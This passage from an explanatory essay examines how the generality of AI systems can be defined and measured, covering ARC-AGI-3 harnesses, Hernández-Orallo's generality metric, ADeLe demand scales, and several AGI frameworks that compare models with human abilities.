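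The score with preserved reasoning is the fairer one for a comparison with people, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The difference between the two harnesses nevertheless led Constantin (2026) to title an article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness built for a particular game, by contrast, brings in its builder's knowledge. The Decoder reports that with one of these, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet likewise rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to all users.

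Priors are much harder to assess. A language model has had an enormous amount of training before its first move. Chollet's formula treats the relevant parts of that training as prior knowledge, but a count of actions leaves them out. Human testers also have years of experience, which for many includes playing video games. The test's unfamiliar rules are meant to make this background irrelevant, but the test can't show how well that has worked.

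The total amount of training is a poor guide to a system's priors. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that was trained only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training it and generating its answers took about four hours on one chip, and it matched language models that are many times larger and were trained on much of the internet. We can't tell which learned more efficiently by Chollet's formula without knowing how much relevant material each was trained on. All of the small network's training was on this kind of puzzle, while most of the language models' training text has nothing to do with coloured grids and so hardly counts in the formula. The small network solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, so this sort of training helped much less on the harder puzzles.

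Chollet also wanted a good test to predict success on real tasks, and the record on this is mixed. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8 per cent on the games. The low score did not mean that the model was incapable of difficult and original work. It was largely due to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

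On Chollet's terms, then, the scores show a large gain in learning unfamiliar rules from little experience, over a narrow scope. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike managing a shop or bringing up a child. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. It designs its tests to find what people still learn more easily than machines, and replaces them once AI can do them. It plans a fourth version for early 2027, to test whether AI can invent new ideas. A perfect score on one version shows that a particular gap between people and machines has closed, but gives little idea of how many others remain.

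### Are humans general?

Chollet measures AI against people because human tasks are the only range of tasks we know how to assess, but he does not think human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are good at fitting flat shapes together, worse with solid ones and almost helpless in four dimensions. They are very good at finding a short route through a few points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a computer following the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

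Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further in December 2025. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

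Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

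LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that it would make no difference if they were, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

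The words "in theory" greatly weaken Hassabis's claim. A short program can try every possible program in turn, giving each a little more time on every round, and check whether any of them solves the problem. With unlimited time and memory, it will eventually solve any problem that has a computable solution it can recognise. By this standard the program is about as general as a brain, though in practice it would need billions of years to solve a moderately hard puzzle. People are interesting because of how much they learn in one lifetime, which the argument about Turing machines doesn't address.

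But by the "tiny sliver" argument, nothing would be general. A rule that takes the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no can be written out as a table with about 10³⁰ entries, and almost none of these rules has a much shorter description. No brain or computer could store such a table, so people, honey bees, Astra and any machine that anybody will ever build can learn only a minute fraction of the rules. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, makes almost every programmable machine general, so we can't use either standard to judge whether a person is more general than a bee.

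Chess does not settle the matter either, because the example mixes capability with generality. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is not good at chess by the standard of computers. That concerns how well people play, which is a separate question from how wide a range of things they can learn. Hassabis's point about the invention of chess is good evidence on the second question. People did not evolve to play chess, yet millions have learned it, as they have learned to read music and fly aeroplanes. Four-dimensional packing is a better example for LeCun's side than chess, since people barely learn it.

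### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal of AI research. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling this ability general and to using human intelligence as the benchmark for progress.

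This definition still relies on a human standard. Its first half refers to the tasks that humans can do. Its second half depends on which other tasks are useful, but the paper leaves "utility" undefined. It mentions economic value and agreement within society as candidates, both of which would be human judgements. The paper treats the choice between them as a side issue, but it can change which system ranks higher, just as task weights can in an average. Chollet is more open about the problem and accepts that the value of a scope is subjective.

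SAI improves on definitions that only list human abilities because it gives credit for useful things people can't do, such as predicting the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Judging usefulness by human standards also restricts a definition much less than limiting it to what humans can do.

Speed of learning is easier to measure than Chollet's efficiency, but it can reflect extensive practice or earlier training. Suppose one system masters a new game in an hour by playing ten million simulated rounds on thousands of chips, and another takes a week but plays only fifty rounds. The first is faster, but the second learns more from each round. Which of them adapts better depends on whether practice is plentiful, as it is in a simulation, or limited, as it is in surgery. A system can also look fast because its developers trained it on something almost identical the month before.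 Chollet's formula would count that training as prior knowledge, but a measure of learning time would leave it out.

The case for SAI also rests on the claim that specialised systems outperform general ones. A system can't spend the same effort on two tasks, and training a network on several tasks at once sometimes makes it worse at each. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They acknowledge that some large models already avoid this problem by sending different tasks to different parts of the same network, and they count this as specialisation. By that definition, a single AI could fold both proteins and laundry if it used different parts of its network for each, and most people would call such a system general.

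## How can generality be measured separately from capability?

An AI that can both predict protein structures and fold laundry may still fold laundry no better than a four-year-old. A single score that combines the range of tasks an AI can do with their difficulty can't show this.

An agent's average result can measure its capability, but the variance of its results cannot separately measure its generality when every answer is either right or wrong. Under this measure, an agent with even results would count as general and one with uneven results as narrow. Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that the variance of right-or-wrong answers depends only on the share that are right. An agent that gets 70 per cent right has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whichever questions those were, so the variance adds no information to the average.

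Grouping the questions into categories makes the variance informative, but the result then depends on the grouping. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. The questions are divided into six tasks of four. The first agent gets at least one question right in every task, while the second gets none right in two of them, so the variance between tasks is 0.016 for the first and 0.203 for the second. The first agent looks more general under this grouping, but when the same questions are grouped by subject, it gets everything in one subject wrong, including the easy questions. The second agent's mistakes are nearly all on hard questions.

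### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define generality by difficulty. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and at none beyond it. That level can be low, so the imaginary household assistant that does easy chores of every kind and nothing harder would qualify.

To measure this, a tester gives each task a difficulty *h* and plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty, ψ(*h*). The plot is called the agent characteristic curve. Four quantities follow from it:

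- **Capability** is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- **M** is the same area with each success multiplied by its difficulty: M = ∫ *h* × ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- **Spread** is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- **Generality** is 1/S.

The formula for spread works because a fully general agent has the smallest M possible for its capability. All its successes are at difficulties from 0 to Ψ, so M equals Ψ²/2 and S is zero. If some of those successes move to harder tasks while the area stays the same, both M and S increase. The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

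Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three agents each have a capability of 5.

| Agent | Tasks it solves | Ψ | M | S | 1/S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All up to 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Second | Half at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third | None up to 5, all above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

If the test has the same number of tasks at each level, all three agents solve half of them and would rank equally by average score.

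The last column is needed because 1/S can flatter an agent that does very little. A fourth agent that solves only the tasks between 9 and 10 has a spread of 4.24, so by 1/S it is more general than the second agent. The normalised version compares each agent only with others of the same capability. On a scale that ends at difficulty *q*, squared spread can range from 0 to 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ), and an agent whose success rate is the same at every level falls exactly halfway, at Ψ(*q* − Ψ). The calculation subtracts S² from this halfway value, divides the result by the halfway value and takes the square root. The fourth agent now scores −1. (The published formula takes the square root of a negative number for every agent on the general side of the midpoint. It works if one takes the root of the size of the number and then restores the sign.)

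Fully general agents are easy to predict because one that can do a given task can also do every easier one. If two such agents differ in capability, the more capable one can do everything the other can, and more. Bennett's definition ranks two systems only when this is true, so it would rank any two fully general agents that differ in capability.

Dhar and colleagues, who define generality as expected performance, also propose a measure based on spread and present it as following the 2021 paper. But their formula is different:

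S² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² × ψ(*h*) d*h*, where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves.

This formula measures how closely an agent's successes cluster, regardless of how difficult the tasks are. The first and third agents both get a spread of 3.23, although one solves all the easy tasks and the other solves none. The second agent gets 6.45. The fourth, which solves no task easier than difficulty 9, gets 0.29 and so ranks as by far the most general of the four. An agent that solved every task from 0 to 10 would get 9.13 and rank as less general than all four. Dhar and colleagues say that a small spread means success on easy tasks followed by a clean decline, which is true of the 2021 formula but not of their own.

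### How far the two numbers come apart

The 2021 measure does not completely separate capability from generality. Suppose a test includes every kind of task, chess makes up 2 per cent of the tasks at each difficulty from 0 to 10, and Deep Blue solves all the chess tasks and nothing else. Its Ψ is 0.2. The household assistant, which solves everything up to difficulty 1, has a Ψ of 1. By this measure, the assistant is five times as capable as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion. Ψ depends on both the share of tasks an agent can solve at each difficulty and how difficult those tasks get, so it measures difficulty alone only when the agent is fully general.

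On a test made up only of chess problems, Deep Blue would have a high Ψ and would probably be close to fully general. The measure of generality applies only to the tasks in the test, which somebody still has to choose.

Normalised generality also depends on where the scale ends. If the tester adds tasks of difficulty 10 to 20 and the second agent fails all of them, its score rises from 0 to 0.82. Its results on the original tasks haven't changed, but the score rises because all its successes are now in the easier half of the scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including some tasks so easy that every agent succeeds and others so hard that every agent fails. This is sensible, because otherwise the tester sees only part of the curve. They also use normalised generality to compare tests with different scales, but it is safer for comparing agents on the same test.

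### People, programs, macaques and rats

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 13 sets of results, most of which other researchers had collected. In the four sets below, difficulty came from the tasks themselves.

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
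| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the mazes, people had to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depended on the size of the maze, how densely the dots were packed and how many steps the route needed. About 13 per cent of people had a generality below zero, meaning they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. The researchers suggest that some of these people used a strategy, such as staying near the middle, that works only in certain mazes. Each person did just 23 mazes, so a few careless mistakes on easy ones could also push generality below zero.

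In the letter series, subjects had to give the next letter or a missing one. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were among the most capable subjects, but they were less general than most people. They could solve difficult series with regular steps but failed on simple ones that followed another kind of rule. Programs that always gave the same letter also had low generality, except the one that always answered "a", which happened to be right on a few easy questions. MagicHaskeller, a program not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

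The object recognition data came from an earlier study of 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were both the most capable and the most general, followed by one of the networks. On the least distorted pictures, only people and macaques were consistently right more than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but this is based on only eight points, one for each kind of subject, and the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty. Over a range like that, an agent that does better overall will almost automatically have a steeper curve.

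The rats had to tell a new scent from up to 72 they had already met. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct choices before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly until its memory is full. But the rats' success declined only slightly as the number of scents grew. A rat might fail with 15 scents and succeed with 55. These rats are not very general by the formula, but it would be strange to call them specialists. More likely, the number of scents is not what makes the task hard for a rat. A low generality score can mean that an agent is narrow or that the tester has measured difficulty badly, and the score alone does not show which.

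### Are more capable agents less general?

There was some reason to expect so. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor in human test scores, found that scores on different tests correlated at 0.78 on average among people of low ability but at only 0.47 among people of normal ability. This suggested that more able people rely less on one general ability and more on separate skills. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and many dispute it. As Hernández-Orallo recounts, a 1995 experiment gave the more able group harder problems, and the difference disappeared. Able people may have solved the original problems mechanically.

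Hernández-Orallo did not find the same effect among programs in a 2015 video game competition or among very simple programs in artificial worlds. In the 2021 results, only one of the 13 correlations between generality and capability was clearly negative, at −0.32, for programs that classify flowers. The next lowest was −0.17, for systems playing Atari games, and most of the rest were slightly positive. On these tests, more capable agents were generally no less general than weaker ones.

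This finding is limited because most of the tests covered only one kind of task. People who solved the hardest mazes also tended to solve the easy ones, but the maze test did not include other kinds of task, such as cooking or settling an argument. Spearman's correlations compared scores on different kinds of test, so both findings could be true.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that generality should be an advantage. An agent has limited resources, such as brain tissue, energy or computation, and easy tasks use less of them. If an animal has the resources for either two easy skills or one difficult one, and the situations that call for each skill are equally common and equally rewarding, it does better with the two easy skills. The argument depends heavily on the rewards being equal. Solving one famous mathematical problem can be worth more to an AI company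 than doing a thousand sums, and in that case the company has good reason to build a specialist system.

### What makes a task difficult?

The measure depends on the difficulty scale. One way to set the scale is to use the results of other agents, so that a task counts as easy if most of them can do it. This needs no theory of the task, but the scale changes with the group of agents. This is a particular problem with AI because anyone can copy a program. If a tester adds a hundred copies of a program that solves only certain hard problems, those problems get rated as easy, and the ordinary agents start to look unusual.

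The other way is to derive difficulty from the task itself, as with the mazes. This is simple enough when the tasks differ only in size or distortion. Comparing different kinds of task requires something more abstract, and for the letter series the researchers used Levin's Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised. Kolmogorov complexity (K) counts only the length of a program, and Kt also takes running time into account:

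Kt = the smallest possible value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

Suppose one program produces a series with 20 bits of code in 1,024 steps, and another does it with 25 bits in 8 steps. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the code length gives 20 + 10 = 30 for the first and 25 + 3 = 28 for the second. If no program does better on either measure, K is 20 and Kt is 28. The second program has the lower total because its speed saves seven bits, while its longer code adds only five.

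Kt uses a logarithm so that it reflects how long a search takes. Searching through all possible programs takes about 2^Kt steps to find the answer. In the example this is about 270 million steps, and each extra unit of Kt doubles it. Kt therefore estimates how much work it takes to discover a solution from nothing. Unlike K, it is computable, at least in principle, because once someone has found a program with a Kt of 30, they need to check only the limited number of programs that could beat it, and only for a limited time.

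Kt agreed fairly well with what people found difficult, although its definition doesn't refer to people. The 48 people had a mean normalised generality of 0.45 on the letter series, so their failures were mostly on the series with higher Kt. But Kt still depends on the choice of computer, as K does. On a machine with a built-in instruction for stepping through the alphabet, Kt would be several bits lower for some series and unchanged for others. The two alphabet-stepping programs had capabilities of only 11 to 12 on this scale, so a few bits could change the order of difficulty.

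The choice of difficulty measure can change the results considerably. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took 419 programs that identify the species of 150 irises from the size of their petals and sepals, and analysed the same set of answers with two reasonable measures of difficulty. On the first, a flower was hard to identify if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. On the second, it was hard if a decision tree, which classifies flowers through a series of questions, needed many questions to classify it. The correlation between generality and capability was −0.32 on the first measure and 0.11 on the second. The most capable program also differed between the two measures, as did the most general.

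The problem gets worse when the test has to cover both people and machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is trivial for a computer and laborious for a person, while judging from a photograph whether a chair will bear someone's weight is easy for a person and hard for a computer. A system that multiplies perfectly and misjudges chairs will have a jagged profile on a scale based on what people find hard, but people would look jagged if the scale were based on the number of operations a computer needs.

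### Eighteen scales instead of one

A later method, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), rates each question separately for 18 demands instead of putting all tasks on a single scale. The demands include logical reasoning, attention, verbal expression, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, describe the method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026).

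The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a well-known puzzle, children have to say where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without Sally seeing. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The team used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

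A language model then gets 18 characteristic curves, one for each demand. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, judged only on questions where no other demand is greater. On natural science, for example, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times each, its average score would fall below 40 per cent. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

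Two of the scales measure sources of difficulty other than the thinking a question requires. One, called volume, rates how long a competent person would need to answer. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get completely right than a question with one, because there are more chances to slip, but it takes no more skill with numbers. The other scale rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one.

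ADeLe gives a profile of abilities instead of a single figure for generality. A narrow system has a few high abilities among many low ones, and the profile shows which they are. The profile can also be used to predict individual results. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where a model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however strong it is on other scales. The ADeLe Team tested the prediction method on questions from tasks it had not seen. Depending on the model, the method had a 0.73 to 0.85 chance of rating a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. A measure of difficulty that predicts failures on unfamiliar tasks is more likely to measure something real than one that only describes existing results.

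The researchers still chose the 18 scales themselves, and they accept that there is no correct answer to how demanding a question is. The jump from level 2 to level 3 on one scale need not be as large as the same jump on another, so a flat profile does not prove that a model is equally good at everything. The first version also covers only text, and the strongest of the 15 models it tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have far surpassed.

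### Failures on easy questions

A fully general agent would never fail an easy task, so failures on easy tasks reveal the most about an agent's generality. Most benchmarks have few easy tasks, because questions that every model answers correctly don't help distinguish between models.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models of mid-2026 on 85 visual questions, such as how many separate loops a tangle contains. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 questions right, or 10.6 per cent, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of question. These models could write complex software and solve difficult mathematical problems. On a scale based on what people find hard, they would resemble the third agent, which fails at easy tasks and succeeds at harder ones.

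The failures are much rarer on a broader test of easy questions from November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about text and images. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try.

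The questions come in families of four close variants, which allowed Kelly and colleagues to test consistency. The five best models scored 100 per cent when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try. Among weaker models, which often could answer correctly but did not do so reliably, the two scores differed by as much as 80 percentage points.

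Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also describes significant progress by models over the previous six months.

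An agent characteristic curve would barely show this unreliability. Suppose a model solves 97 per cent of tasks at every level up to 10 and none from there to 20. Its normalised generality is 0.99, almost the maximum. The score would be the same whether the model always failed on the same 3 per cent of tasks or failed occasionally on any task. Users could learn to avoid tasks the model always fails, but if any task might fail, they would have to check everything. A tester could tell the two apart by plotting a second curve that counts a task as solved only if the model gets it right every time.

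## How general are AI systems when compared with human abilities?

One way to test a system's generality is to use the range of tasks people can do with their minds. The system then counts as general to the extent that it matches people across that range.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which grade AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is a kind of capability, measured against people instead of a scale of difficulty. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general, where "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

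Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue as Virtuoso Narrow AI and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman Narrow AI. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". It was Competent at writing short essays and simple programs, but a Competent AGI has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks.

The axes of generality and performance are linked, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. The same system can therefore be general at a low level and narrow at a higher one. They classify the language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI and, for a few tasks, as Competent Narrow AI. They leave open which tasks belong in the range and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too.

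In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and that a binary split between narrow and general is too coarse for forecasting a system's effects. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
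| G.2 | A family of similar tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that draw on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human thought | – |
| G.5 | All of them | – |

The third grade, G.3, is broad. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a web browser. No one can tell when a system has reached G.4 without a list of domains to count. Driving, parking and planning a route could be one domain or three, and counting them as three would bring a self-driving car closer to a majority.

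### Ten abilities from human testing

Psychologists classify human mental abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on over a century of statistical work on which mental tests people tend to do similarly well on. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual processing above them, and a general factor at the top. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth a tenth of an AI system's total score.

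| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
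| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

The models' abilities are very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues find that the models are strongest in abilities that benefit from huge amounts of training data. A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored nothing.

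The scores date from October 2025 and are no guide to current systems. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models. Later systems have probably narrowed some of GPT-5's gaps. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-6 Astra has since mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3, which require something similar. Visual perception has remained a weak point, and was the main source of wrong answers to the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

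The definition specifies kinds of task and lets the tester choose the questions, so anyone could score a newer model. It is also harder for a company to train its model on a test whose questions aren't fixed. But two testers may give the same model different totals, so a small difference between models scored by different people would mean little.

A score of 100 per cent is also a higher standard than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, and that a college degree is not enough. Many graduates would presumably score less, and so would not meet this standard for AGI.

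### How much should a zero count?

An average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory storage, and would then be like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Using the geometric mean instead gives a very different result. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean is zero. GPT-4's is also zero, although GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten abilities.

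Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the two. General intelligence, on this view, requires adequate ability in every essential area, because a severe weakness in one limits what a system can do with the others. The measure uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much strong scores can compensate for weak ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent.

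These figures depend heavily on how one treats a zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, so GPT-5's geometric mean is reported as 16 instead of 0. If the replacement were 1 per cent of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the final score would rise from 24 to about 36. Hendrycks and colleagues publish only whole points, each worth a tenth of an ability, and say that both models lack "appreciable" long-term storage. The models' zero scores could therefore stand for very small ones, and we can't determine from the data which replacement is right.

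Fourati also considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent for long-term storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its score on the new measure would jump from 24 to about 55. A jump of that size is reasonable if memory is a bottleneck for everything else. But that is an assumption of the formula, which would penalise a zero for musical rhythm just as heavily if rhythm were one of the ten abilities.

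As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than its ordinary average is. The stronger version of the model solved about 18 per cent of those puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are. If ARC Prize had included easier ones, the match would have disappeared without any change in GPT-5.

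### Abilities that hold each other up

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to treating intelligence as a checklist. Members of a biological species share many traits because reproduction and common ancestry keep the traits together, and Reynolds suggests that human abilities form a similar cluster. They support one another, and when one weakens, others compensate, as when a tired person relies on familiar routines. On this view, a test of general intelligence should check which abilities the others depend on and whether the whole set survives a change of conditions.

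Because of the first point, Reynolds replaces equal weights with weights based mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people. In an illustrative set, reasoning gets 14 per cent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, and speed 6. Long-term storage gets 7, less than under equal weights, even though Reynolds's main complaint is that equal weights are too lenient on systems that can't retain anything. The new weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64. Weights from human data can't show how much a total lack of memory matters, because hardly anyone who takes the tests has that problem.

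The second point is stronger. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. A single test today would record only the 70. Reynolds proposes three further measures: whether the profile keeps its shape when conditions change, whether the system retains what it was taught across sessions, and whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can try again. The second measure would directly test the ability on which both GPT models scored zero. The first is flawed because it relies on the correlation between the old and new profiles, so a system whose ten scores all halved would count as perfectly stable.

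### Percentiles instead of points

Google DeepMind's newer framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties and has no total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing and managing one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning or resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these building blocks.

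The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it has separate headings for attention and metacognition instead of mathematics and general knowledge. A model that is excellent at mathematics but cannot identify which of its answers are guesses would therefore look worse on this list than on theirs.

The procedure has three stages:

- **Test the system** on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check them and the results.
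- **Test people** on the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least a secondary education.
- **Build a profile** that shows, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

A program's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose one educated adult in ten can read French, and a program translates French as well as the median French reader. Levels of AGI compares the program only with people who have the skill, which puts it at the 50th percentile. The newer framework compares it with all educated adults, which puts it at about the 95th.

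Choices like this can decide whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based purely on task performance. It failed under Levels of AGI, the ten-ability score and Chollet's definition by learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones alone selected and scored the definitions, so others might assess them differently, but the claim clearly falls short of the ten-ability definition because it covers only "many" tasks and that definition requires a match in all ten abilities.

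Burnell and colleagues describe example profiles of three imaginary systems. A system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

Few people are likely to fit the second profile, which requires being above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would fit it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be only about one in eleven (assuming bell-shaped score distributions). By this standard, most people have a significant weakness somewhere, which fits the view that human intelligence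 is specialised. It might be fairer to ask whether a system's profile is more uneven than a typical person's, which could be tested with the human data that the framework calls for.

Nobody can fill in a complete profile until the tests exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests, and many of the good tests are public, so AI systems may have been trained on them. In March 2026, the researchers announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. The prizes were for designing tests, so even the winning entries would not provide a full profile of any AI system.

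### Do human categories suit machines?

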